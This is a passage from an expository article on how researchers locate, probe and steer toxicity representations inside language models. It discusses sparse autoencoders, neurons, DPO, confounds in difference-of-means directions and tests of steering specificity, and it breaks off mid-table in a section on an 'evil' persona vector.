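| Toxicity ($g$), insult only ($s_1$), threat only ($s_2$) | 1 for toxicity, 1 for insult | $2\lambda$ |
| Toxic insult ($g+s_1$) and toxic threat ($g+s_2$), each scaled to length 1 | 1.41 for toxic insult | $1.41\lambda$ |

Threats incur the same training penalty as insults, so training would favour the second set, which has no toxicity feature. A researcher who searched the list would find features for insults and threats and might wrongly conclude that the model has no general category. The two features would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but the equilateral triangle shows that this isn't reliable evidence of a shared category either.

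The training text matters too. An autoencoder trained on text with very little abuse has almost nothing to gain from a toxicity feature.

After training, the autoencoder's features have only numbers. A person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature has its highest values and suggests a name. A feature whose top twenty texts are all insults could respond to hostility, to insulting words, or to short sentences that begin with "you". The top texts alone may not distinguish these possibilities, so the name is a hypothesis to test on other texts, including friendly swearing and polite threats.

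Methods that use labels often detect or steer a particular concept better than sparse autoencoders do. Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts and found that even simple baselines were better than sparse autoencoders for steering. This is a good reason for an engineer to use labels, but it is weaker evidence about the model's own categories, because a method trained on a label has an advantage on tests that use that label, whether or not the model divides texts the same way.

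### Single neurons

Unlike clusters and autoencoder features, neurons have the advantage of being parts of the model itself, so researchers don't need an algorithm to construct them. Many researchers still avoid working with single neurons because they believe most can't be interpreted.

A neuron $i$ in a typical layer computes a number $m_i$ from the current activation and adds $m_i v_i$ to that activation, where $v_i$ is a fixed vector. One can name a neuron by the texts that give it a high $m_i$, or by the words that $v_i$ makes more likely. The two names may differ. For example, a neuron might respond to insults but make the words of an apology more likely.

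One can use a neuron to detect harmful text by treating $m_i$ as a score. Researchers use the labels to choose the neuron. *SGM* uses labelled examples to rate the neurons. Duan and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on Jigsaw labels and selected the neurons whose $v_i$ was most similar to the probe. Both procedures would rank some neuron highest even in a model with no toxicity neurons.

The top-ranked neuron can look impressive by chance. GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 neurons. If none of them were related to toxicity and their values varied independently, the best one on 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic texts would still have an AUROC of about 0.75. (A single neuron's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058, and the highest of 98,000 such values is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the average.) Researchers therefore have to test the neuron on texts they did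 not use to choose it, and those texts should separate toxicity from features that usually accompany it, such as profanity.

Duan and colleagues found that in Qwen3, when a neuron's value $m_i$ was negative, neurons they had classified as non-toxic promoted swearwords and those they had classified as toxic promoted harmless word fragments. This is partly arithmetic, since they had chosen the non-toxic neurons for pointing away from the probe, and multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses it. But it means that "toxic neuron" is an incomplete description unless one also says when the neuron's value is positive.

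The researchers also switched off the 500 neurons most similar to the probe. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. They conclude that other neurons can produce toxic text in combination. Similarity to the probe may also have been a poor way to find the neurons that matter. In either case, these 500 neurons aren't the model's category of toxicity.

### Natural language autoencoders

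Autoencoder features and neurons both produce numbers that someone has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and similar tools "don't speak for themselves", and introduces a method that produces a written description instead.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a text description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the original's information.

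One could apply this to an abusive comment, without building a toxic/non-toxic contrast set, and check whether the description includes abuse. If it did for all of insults, threats and slurs, but not for friendly swearing, that would be some evidence for a general category. The description could also contain a distinction the experimenter hadn't thought of, which would avoid the main limitation of a contrast set.

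The verbalizer is a language model that has learned what people call toxic. Suppose an activation reveals only that the text contains the word "idiot". The verbalizer could infer that the comment is probably an insult and describe it as hostile. If the model under study had never made that inference, the category would come from the verbalizer.

Human wording also influences the training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a three-stage version of the method. The verbalizer and the reconstructor each learn from examples first, and training minimises the reconstruction error only in the final stage. This version also uses a prompt for Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the researchers modified that prompt in their experiments. Both the examples and the prompt could affect whether descriptions use a word like "toxic" or a more specific one like "sarcastic".

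In a control run with the original prompt, the autoencoder explained 70% of the variance in activations from a Qwen model, where 100% would be perfect reconstruction and 0% would be no better than guessing the average activation every time. Information about toxicity could easily be in the remaining 30%, because a direction can separate two groups of texts well and still account for very little of the total variation. The activation may therefore contain information about toxicity even if the description doesn't mention it.

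The reconstructor can be used to compare names. A researcher could take a description that contains "hostile", replace the word with "profane", and measure which version gives an activation closer to the original. Across many texts, including polite threats and friendly swearing, this would test the two names against the model's activations and not just a reader's impression. But the reconstructor learned how to interpret these words from the verbalizer's descriptions. If the verbalizer regularly used "hostile" for profane text, the reconstructor would learn to associate "hostile" with the activations for profane text, and the comparison would favour the wrong name.

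## Whether the model uses the toxicity direction

Probes, clusters and written descriptions can show what information a model's activations contain, but the model may never use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

A model could use information about toxicity to interpret a comment it has received or to choose its own words, and these two uses may involve different internal states. *Redefining Experts* (2025) criticises earlier work for confusing the neurons that detect toxicity with those that generate it.

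### Preference training and "toxic" neurons

Much of the evidence about generation comes from models that developers have trained to be less toxic. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

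Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives a continuation, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula has no term for toxicity, so the pairs alone determine what the model learns to avoid.

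Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what DPO changes inside GPT-2 Medium. They trained a toxicity probe on the model's last-layer activations for Jigsaw comments, averaged over all tokens. The probe classified 94% of unseen comments correctly. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector $v_i$ to the activation, and they picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe.

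One of these vectors promotes the words "idiots" and "smug", another promotes "disgrace" and "coward", and a third promotes sexual words. The researchers also computed the main directions that the 128 vectors share, and two of the top three gave mostly sexual words. So "toxic" covered both abuse and sex even among the neurons most similar to the probe.

Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the model's mean toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Subtracting one neuron's output vector lowered it to 0.305. In one example, GPT-2 originally continued "Holy" with a swearword and "I'm so glad I got this book". With the neuron's vector subtracted, it wrote "Holy Cow! I've been waiting for this for a while." The intervention removed the swearing but kept the cheerful tone.

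Subtraction works at the last layer because, apart from some rescaling, the model scores each possible next word $w$ by the dot product of the final activation with a vector $e_w$ for that word. Subtracting $\alpha u$ from the activation therefore lowers the word's score by $\alpha\, e_w \cdot u$. If $u$ points towards the vectors for swearwords, swearwords become less likely whether or not any earlier layer used $u$ to distinguish toxic text from other text.

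Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations for DPO, producing the toxic ones by steering GPT-2 with the toxicity probe. Jigsaw's labels therefore influenced both the choice of neurons and the text that training discouraged. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the model's weights. The toxic neurons' output vectors remained, but the neurons were less active. The researchers concluded that many small changes in earlier layers had moved the activations away from the region that triggers these neurons, and that the model had bypassed its ability to write toxic text without losing it.

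To test this, they multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten in the trained model, which made the neurons easier to trigger. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its level before training, while the quality measures hardly changed. These neurons can therefore produce toxic text when they activate strongly enough. The experiment doesn't show how much of DPO's effect came from keeping them from activating.

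### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons in four models. (Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, is a co-author.) They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one version or run of a model into another, to set the original model's toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If quieting those neurons is the main mechanism, the patched model should be almost as non-toxic as the trained one.

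| Model | Original toxicity | With 256 toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

These were the 256 neurons most similar to a Jigsaw probe. Patching only the neurons whose output vectors translated into at least one toxic word explained 20% of the effect in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other models.

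The earlier account was therefore incomplete, but it has some support in GPT-2 Medium, where 256 neurons, only about 0.3% of the total, explain 24% of the effect. In Llama and Gemma, the corresponding neurons explain almost nothing.

Most of the effect comes from small changes across the whole model. A neuron with current value $m_i$ contributes $m_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$ to the activation along the probe's direction $w$, which is scaled to length 1. Yang and colleagues took the neurons whose contribution decreased and sorted them into four groups. The last column below gives the shares measured in Llama, and the other values are invented to show how each group works.

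| Output vector | Neuron's value before and after DPO | Contribution before and after DPO | Share of these neurons in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with the probe | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.45 | 25.4% |
| Points with the probe | −0.50, −0.55 | −0.50, −0.55 | 24.4% |
| Points against the probe | 0.50, 0.55 | −0.50, −0.55 | 24.6% |
| Points against the probe | −0.50, −0.45 | 0.50, 0.45 | 25.5% |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. But the groups are the four possible combinations of signs, so any neuron whose contribution falls must belong to one. The grouping doesn't show that the model has four mechanisms for handling toxicity.

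In Llama, the toxicity contributions of 53% of neurons fell and those of the other 47% rose. We'd expect a nearly even split like this if the direction a neuron pointed relative to the probe had little effect on how DPO changed it. Across the four models, the change in a neuron's value had almost no correlation with its similarity to the probe (0.001 to 0.004). DPO's effect is therefore the small difference between a very large number of opposing changes. Patching can outperform DPO because it leaves out the changes that increase toxicity.

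The probe's direction predicts which neuron changes affect toxicity. When the researchers patched only the neurons whose contributions along that direction had risen, toxicity increased in every model, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2. This is good causal evidence that activity along the direction affects the output.

However, a much cruder direction has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues took the average vector for five rude words and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They then changed the values of just over half of the neurons by 1%, raising or lowering each one according to its alignment with this direction. This achieved 70% to 88% of the reduction that the same procedure achieved with the Jigsaw probe, which was trained on half a million labelled comments. This suggests that much of the probe's causal effect comes from vocabulary.

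### What the dispute implies about a toxicity category

Yang and colleagues' results make it unlikely that DPO works mainly by avoiding a few neurons in the larger models, as Lee and colleagues proposed. If it did, those neurons would be a good candidate for a category that the model uses when writing. The category would be odd, since it would include sexual vocabulary, but researchers could locate it in a specific part of the model.

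A category could still be spread across many neurons. An activation is a sum of contributions, so thousands of neurons could together produce one state that later layers respond to.

Toxicity could also involve several directions. Yang and colleagues tried three in GPT-2, which translated into strong swearwords, milder insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of neurons pointed with at least one of the three and against another, and concluded that they couldn't define coherent groups of toxic neurons. But the three directions are at right angles, so a random vector is equally likely to have any of the eight combinations of pointing with or against them. Six of the eight are mixed, so we'd expect about 75% of neurons to have conflicting signs even if they had nothing to do with toxicity. The 74.7% figure therefore isn't evidence for either one category or several.

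### Toxicity in the prompt and in the reply

Both studies of DPO concern how a model writes. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) also examines how models process the text they receive. It covers more than 20 models from families such as OLMo, Llama and Mistral, using 22,000 text openings. Perspective scored each opening and 25 continuations for six of its attributes, including general toxicity, profanity and threat.

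The researchers trained probes to predict these scores in four scenarios. The last column gives the highest correlation between predicted and actual scores at any layer, averaged over six models and all six attributes.

| Scenario | Activations come from | Probe predicts toxicity of | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | Continuation | Prompt | 0.73 |
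| Output | Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Most toxic continuation | 0.67 |

The backward result doesn't by itself show that a model is already set to produce toxic text before it writes anything. Toxic prompts tend to get more toxic continuations, so a probe could do fairly well here just by detecting how toxic the prompt is.

Information about toxicity was strongest in the first third of the layers. Attributes that depend heavily on single words were easier to detect than threats, which depend more on context. Sexually explicit content was easiest to detect in early layers, while identity attacks peaked later, around layer 7. Lee and colleagues had found their toxic neurons mostly in the middle and later layers. The two results are compatible, because early layers may record which words are in the prompt while later ones turn the model's processing into output.

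The study's most interesting claim is that models that encode a prompt's toxicity more strongly write less toxic text. In the forward scenario with toxic prompts, the correlation across models was −0.89. If this relationship is causal, the models use information about toxicity to avoid writing toxic text. Across attributes, the correlation was positive, reaching up to 0.81, so models wrote more toxic text of the kinds they encoded most strongly. Both findings can be true because profanity, for example, may be easier than a threat to recognise and to repeat, while a model that recognises profanity especially well may still repeat it less than other models do.

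However, the correlation across models is seriously confounded by instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The correlation compares six models before and after this tuning. On toxic prompts, the untuned models all had average worst-case toxicity scores between 0.58 and 0.63, while the tuned ones averaged 0.33. The correlation therefore largely reflects the difference between tuned and untuned models, and tuning changes much more than how a model encodes toxicity. The milder replies could also cause the stronger forward result, because if a tuned model answers abuse with a refusal, the activations for that refusal reveal that the prompt was toxic.

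To test for causation, Waldis and colleagues skipped each layer from 2 to 10, one at a time, in the untuned OLMo model. On a 0–100 scale, worst-case toxicity rose by 2.0 points on average and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. The largest increase was 16.0 points, for profanity, while threats increased only slightly.

This is weak evidence for a causal link. Skipping a layer removes everything that layer does, including its processing of grammar and topic, but leaves what earlier layers added about toxicity. Harding's test for use requires a much more targeted intervention. A damaged model might repeat more of the prompt's swearwords because it is worse at finding a suitable continuation.

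Another result in the same paper counts against the claim. The researchers examined three models that others had made less toxic with DPO. Llama-3's score on toxic prompts, for example, had fallen from 0.63 to 0.29. These models encoded toxicity less strongly than the originals, and they had also lost information about prompt length. So a model can become much less toxic while encoding less about toxicity.

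### Training a model against its own probe

If a model uses a probe's direction to write toxic text, training it to score lower on the probe should make its text less toxic. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* with Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not been trained to avoid toxic replies. They had it reply to toxic comments, labelled its replies with a separate toxicity classifier, and trained probes on its activations.

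In one experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict toxic comments and added a penalty whenever a probe gave its activations a high toxicity score. After training, 38 of the model's replies to 100 test prompts were toxic without the penalty and 35 were toxic with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Since the penalty acted directly on the activations along the probe's direction, this result gives little reason to think that the direction controls how toxic the model's replies are.

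The researchers also trained the model with DPO. The model generated five replies to each prompt, and the researchers used either a probe or the text classifier to select the preferred and rejected replies. The table gives the share of toxic replies and how well new probes, trained after DPO, detected toxicity.

| Who chose the pairs | Toxic replies | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO (original model) | 23% | – |
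| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Toxicity remained easy to detect after the model had learned to avoid it, particularly when probes had chosen the training pairs. A model can therefore write less toxic text and still keep the information that a probe uses to detect toxicity. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes rewards the model for keeping the features that separate good replies from bad ones. They ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy, so the ranking of the methods may change if the experiments are repeated.

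Their ten probes also show that the data only loosely determine a direction. Each was trained on a different set of 500 examples of the same kind, and the average cosine similarity between two probes was only 0.25. Although all ten can detect toxicity, their directions are too different to all be the one that the model uses.

### Good detectors and good steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best changes the model's behaviour. They studied truthfulness and sentiment, not toxicity, in three models from different families. Starting from the difference of means $u$, they computed a range of directions

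$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} u$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much activations vary within each group and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot within a group, because they are less reliable for telling the groups apart. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result is just the difference of means.

In the two-number model, the difference of means is (1, 1.4), where the first number reflects hostility and the second profanity. Only profanity varies within the groups, with an average variance of 0.5. The formula divides 1 by $\lambda$ and 1.4 by $0.5 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the result is proportional to (1, 0.47). This direction scores polite threats at 1 and friendly swearing at 0.93, so a suitable threshold classifies every text correctly. The difference of means scores them at 1 and 2.8, so it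 wrongly ranks friendly swearing as more toxic.

Now suppose that, in later layers, only the second number affects whether the model swears. A push of length 1 along the difference of means changes that number by 0.81, while the same push along the better detector changes it by 0.42. The difference of means therefore has almost twice the effect on swearing, even though it is the worse detector of toxicity. A classifier that equates swearing with toxicity would then make the difference of means look like the better toxicity direction.

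Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split in real models. They compared directions when steering with each one changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering directions were always closer to the difference of means than the best detectors were. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

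They also tested random directions. Steering the models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer made them admit it on an extra 18% to 44% of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Random directions with the same side effects added 1% to 9%. Because random steering can also change behaviour in the expected way, it is a useful control for experiments on toxicity.

A direction may also separate toxic text from other text without giving useful control over the model's output. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) computed the difference between mean activations on ToxiGen's toxic and harmless statements. When this direction was ablated, the model no longer refused outright, but it still did not write toxic text. The paper concluded that this was not a valid direction for toxicity.

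### Why a successful intervention can mislead

Researchers disagree about where toxicity is located in a model, yet interventions at each proposed location reduce it. Lee and colleagues pointed to individual neurons, whereas *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) argues for a set of directions shared across the whole model. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) compares activations for toxic and neutral prompts to find the layers and neurons that differ most, and finds that early layers contribute disproportionately. Turning these neurons down, or making small edits to the weights, reduced toxicity in five models across 90 test configurations. If interventions work in so many places, success in one of them is weak evidence that the model's toxicity category is there.

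In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used 1,298 harmless-looking prompts that led GPT-2 XL to write toxic text. To locate the cause, they corrupted the model's activations for the most provocative phrase in each prompt, restored the original activations at one layer, and measured how much the probability of the toxic word recovered. Restoring any of the first six layers had the largest effect.

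When the researchers edited several layers to make the model give a stock refusal, the share of toxic outputs fell from 62.9% to 53.4% with the traced layers and to 28.6% with randomly chosen ones. If the traced layers were the best place to intervene, editing them should have worked better. The two edits made the model about equally bad at predicting text, but the random edits produced some broken output. Broken text can score as non-toxic because it is meaningless, so a low toxicity score does not show that an edit reached the part of the model responsible for toxicity.

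Changing an activation along a direction can change the output in a controlled way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem, often called a subspace illusion. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for toxic text and 0 for other text, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but raising it would make the model write more swearwords. The model's output therefore doesn't normally depend on either number.

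An experimenter tests the diagonal direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, by patching, which replaces the part of one activation that lies along the direction with the corresponding part of another.

| Text | Original activation | Patched along the diagonal with the other text's value | Effect on swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | More |
| Toxic | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | Less |

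The diagonal direction separates the two kinds of text perfectly, and patching along it changes the model's behaviour as expected in both cases. The experimenter would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to represent toxicity. The separation comes entirely from the first number and the change in behaviour entirely from the second, and the two numbers are connected only because the experimenter's direction combines them.

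Patching each number separately would reveal the mistake, since neither has an effect on its own. The difference of means would avoid it here, because the second number is the same in both groups and cancels out, leaving (1, 0). The risk is greater when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most, since they can find combinations like the diagonal. In a real model with thousands of numbers per activation, they also don't know in advance which parts to test separately.

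## Whether the direction stands for toxicity or for something that accompanies it

Even if a model's later layers respond to a toxicity direction, and pushing against it makes the model's text less toxic, the direction could work mainly through profanity, anger or another property that often accompanies toxicity. A direction's specificity is the degree to which it tracks or changes the property it is named after and not related ones.

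*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity in steering. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means closely related properties don't change. For example, a model steered away from toxicity should still be able to swear in a friendly way or describe an assault in a news report. Robust specificity means those related properties also stay unchanged on unfamiliar or adversarial prompts. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks the paper reviews, eight checked fluency or general performance, two checked related properties at least partly, and none checked robustness.

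### How a confound enters a difference of means

Confounds enter a difference of means in the same way as the internal categories in the earlier formula. Suppose that toxicity adds a vector $a$ to a text's activation, and that each confound $k$ adds $v_k$ to the texts that have it, a share $p_k$ of the toxic group and $q_k$ of the non-toxic group. If everything else averages out to the same value $b$ in both groups, the group averages are

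$$\mu_{\text{toxic}} = b + a + \sum_k p_k v_k \qquad \mu_{\text{non-toxic}} = b + \sum_k q_k v_k$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$u = a + \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, v_k$$

The difference of means is therefore the effect of toxicity plus a contribution from each confound, equal to the confound's imbalance between the groups times its effect on the activations. Even a slightly imbalanced confound can contribute more than toxicity if its effect is large.

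In the two-number model from earlier, profanity adds (0, 2) and occurs in 80% of the toxic texts and 10% of the others. It therefore contributes 0.7 × (0, 2) = (0, 1.4) to the direction (1, 1.4). If the collector makes profanity equally common in both groups, the direction becomes (1, 0), which is the effect of hostility alone.

The collector can remove profanity from the direction without new texts, as long as the toxic and non-toxic groups each include some profane texts and some clean ones. Among the profane texts, the toxic average minus the non-toxic average is (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0). Among the clean texts, it is (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0). The average of these two differences is the direction with profanity removed. The method fails if every toxic text is profane and no non-toxic text is, because the profane texts are then all toxic and the clean texts all non-toxic, which leaves no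 difference to compute within either set.

Balancing only works for confounds that somebody has thought of and can measure. Suppose a third number in the activations rises by 3 when a text addresses the reader as "you", which 70% of the toxic texts and 30% of the others do. With profanity balanced, the direction is (1, 0, 1.2), so it gives more weight to direct address than to hostility. Balancing can also introduce new confounds. If the friendly swearing comes from a gaming forum, the non-toxic group will contain more gaming vocabulary than before.

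The formula also assumes that effects add up, but a swearword may affect the activation differently in an insult and in a compliment. Suppose texts that are both hostile and profane get an extra vector $w$. If a share $p$ of each group is profane, the balanced direction is $a + p\,w$. Balancing profanity at 10% and at 80% would then give different directions, and neither would be a mistake.

### Matched pairs

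Another approach is to rewrite each toxic text as a harmless one and compare the two versions. Whatever the rewrite preserves cancels out, even if nobody has listed it as a confound. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a collection of such pairs called ParaTox. A language model, Vicuna-13B, paraphrased sentences from two hate-speech datasets into toxic and non-toxic versions with the same content. Vicuna's style should largely cancel out because it wrote both versions, and so should the name of the group the sentence is about, because the content is the same.

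But pairs can make the vocabulary problem worse, because the easiest way to make an insult harmless is to delete the rude words. If someone rewrote every toxic text in the two-number model as friendly and clean, the direction would be (1, 1.6) − (0, 0) = (1, 1.6), which gives profanity more weight than the direction from the unmatched texts did. To isolate hostility, the rewriter would have to keep the swearing, for instance by turning "You're a bloody disgrace" into "You're a bloody genius".

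Wang and colleagues also try to correct for confounds that nobody has named. They compress the activations of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, into 32 numbers meant to capture shared influences such as topic and style. They then rate each head by how well it predicts toxicity after accounting for those numbers. This may correct too much, because toxicity probably affects many heads at once, so the 32 numbers could partly record toxicity itself. The researchers don't claim to have fully identified what causes what inside the model.

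Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a confound that looked like a success. The models they studied had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Their main example, a small Llama model, always answered that the statement followed, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between the model's average activations when it succeeded and when it failed. Steering with this vector raised accuracy on the contradictions from 0% to 100%.

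But whether the model was right depended almost entirely on which of the two answers it gave, so the vector mostly captured a preference for one answer. When the researchers applied it to problems the model had already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now reported contradictions where there were none. They suggest balancing the two answers among the successes and failures, or removing the part of the vector that points towards either answer. They also recommend testing any steering vector on cases the model already handles correctly. For a toxicity direction, friendly swearing would be a good test.

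### Comparing a direction with its rivals

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors. This shows whether the vector has more effect than a random one, but not whether a vector for a related property would have the same effect. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) introduce a "competing-target test", which compares vectors for related properties, and apply it to two ethical theories. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it, while in act utilitarianism it depends on how much welfare results.

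The test has four steps:

1. Xu and Sun gave 64 moral dilemmas to three models, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They asked for a decision with reasons, either neutrally or with an instruction that defined one of the theories. The average change in activations gave a vector for that theory.
2. They steered each model with each vector on eight new dilemmas. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning and, separately, for utilitarian reasoning.
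3. For each theory, they took its score under its own vector and subtracted its score under the rival vector. The average of the two results is the specificity.
4. They checked whether the data ruled out a specificity of 1/12 or more, the smallest gain they counted as useful. Failing to find a difference would not have been enough, since that can happen when there is too little data.

Suppose that unsteered answers score 0.50 for both kinds of reasoning. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.60 and the utilitarian score to 0.58, while the utilitarian vector raises both to 0.59. The specificity is only 0.01, because either vector works almost equally well for either theory. Looking only at each vector's effect on its own theory would suggest success, since both scores rise by at least 0.09, which is more than 1/12.

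The real results were similar. The two instructions in the prompt produced differences of 0.74 to 0.98, so the scoring could tell the theories apart. But the vectors moved both scores alike. Xu and Sun tried three ways of computing the vectors at two strengths, and specificity was below 1/12 in all six cases for every model. The highest specificity compatible with the data was about 0.05. Sometimes the two vectors produced the same answer word for word.

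To see why, they split the Kantian vector $v_K$ and the utilitarian vector $v_U$ into a shared part and a specific part:

$$s = \frac{v_K + v_U}{2} \qquad d = \frac{v_K - v_U}{2}$$

The Kantian vector is then $s + d$ and the utilitarian vector is $s - d$. If both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $c$, the squared length of $d$ is $(1-c)/2$. The similarity was 0.85 to 0.90, so only 5–8% of each vector's squared length was specific to its theory. The shared part, $s$, closely resembled the vector for an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory. In terms of the confound formula, every prompt on one side of the comparison included a request to apply a theory, and none on the other side did.

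Xu and Sun also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which had a similarity of 0.2 to 0.5, so 25–40% of their squared length was specific. At twice their natural strength (the size of the original change in activations), each moved answers towards its own tone, and specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, so the test can detect specific vectors. At the same strength, the theory vectors' specificity exceeded 1/12 only in OLMo, where both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one more.

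The study is small, with eight dilemmas in most experiments and 32 in one main setting, and language models scored the answers. A second model's scores agreed only weakly with the first's about which answers were Kantian, but they also put the vectors below the margin. The identical answers are also good evidence, because they don't depend on scoring.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a related control with matched pairs of concepts, such as Paris and Tokyo. The researchers found no significant trend with model scale when they measured specificity across 24 concepts, although steering had at first seemed to change systematically with scale.

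### How the test could work for toxicity

Xu and Sun did not test toxicity, so what follows is a sketch of how someone could apply their method, with invented numbers. The experimenter would use the same model and procedure to build a toxicity vector and a vector for each of three rivals:

| Vector | Texts with the property | Texts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Comments labelled toxic | Comments labelled non-toxic |
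| Profanity | Friendly comments with swearing | Friendly comments without swearing |
| Anger | Angry complaints about a cancelled train | Calm complaints about the same train |
| Negative sentiment | Bad film reviews | Good film reviews |

The experimenter would then steer the model away from toxicity, profanity, anger and negative sentiment, one at a time, and have people score every continuation for all four. If the toxicity vector lowered the toxicity score by 0.30 and the profanity vector lowered it by 0.28, that would suggest the toxicity vector does little more than suppress swearing. If the profanity vector lowered the toxicity score by only 0.10, that explanation would be much less plausible, but anger or negative sentiment could still account for the effect.

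A toxicity vector might well do badly on this test, because Yang and colleagues made a direction from ten rude and friendly words, and it had most of the effect of a Jigsaw probe.

Insulting words are part of what people mean by toxicity, so toxicity and profanity are not rivals in quite the way that the two ethical theories are. Some overlap between the vectors would therefore be legitimate, and the experimenter should decide how much to allow before seeing the results. The experimenter would also need to check that the scorers can tell friendly swearing from polite threats, by prompting the model for both. If they couldn't, the vectors would look interchangeable whether or not they were.

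### An "evil" vector that also responded to dread

In 2026, researchers examined a vector for "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They used Anthropic's *persona vectors* method, which starts from the name and description of a personality trait. They prompted the model to give evil and normal answers to the same questions, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

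The vector passed the usual checks. Another language model gave the steered answers an average of 92.89 out of 100 for evil. The researchers also fed the steered answers to the unmodified model, and its activations along the vector were far higher than for normal answers.

The researchers then asked the steered model what the vector meant. Its replies were somewhat incoherent, so they taught the model a new word instead, using a technique from *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). The technique adds one word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents this word at the input, until a request such as "Give me a zorp answer" produces the intended kind of answer. One can then ask the model for synonyms of "zorp".

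Hewitt and colleagues tested this on seven simple concepts, including flattery and short answers. On average, the new words produced 92% of the change in behaviour that the training examples showed. They also replaced each new word with the model's own description of it. Long descriptions produced 83% of the change, but the best single synonyms produced only 39%.

Some synonyms worked even though people would not understand them. For a word that produced single-sentence answers, the model generated the synonym "lack", and prompting it for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. So a model's description of a concept can be accurate for the model and still mislead a human reader.

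In the "evil" experiment, a new word trained on the original evil answers seemed to mean evil. But when the researchers trained a new word on the steered answers, the model described it mainly as existential dread, with only a hint of evil. To test this description, they prompted the ordinary model to write answers that conveyed dread but not evil.

| Answers | Evil score | Position along the "evil" vector |
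|---|---|---|
| Steered with the vector | 92.89 | High |
| Produced by the new word trained on steered answers | 80.21 | Highest |
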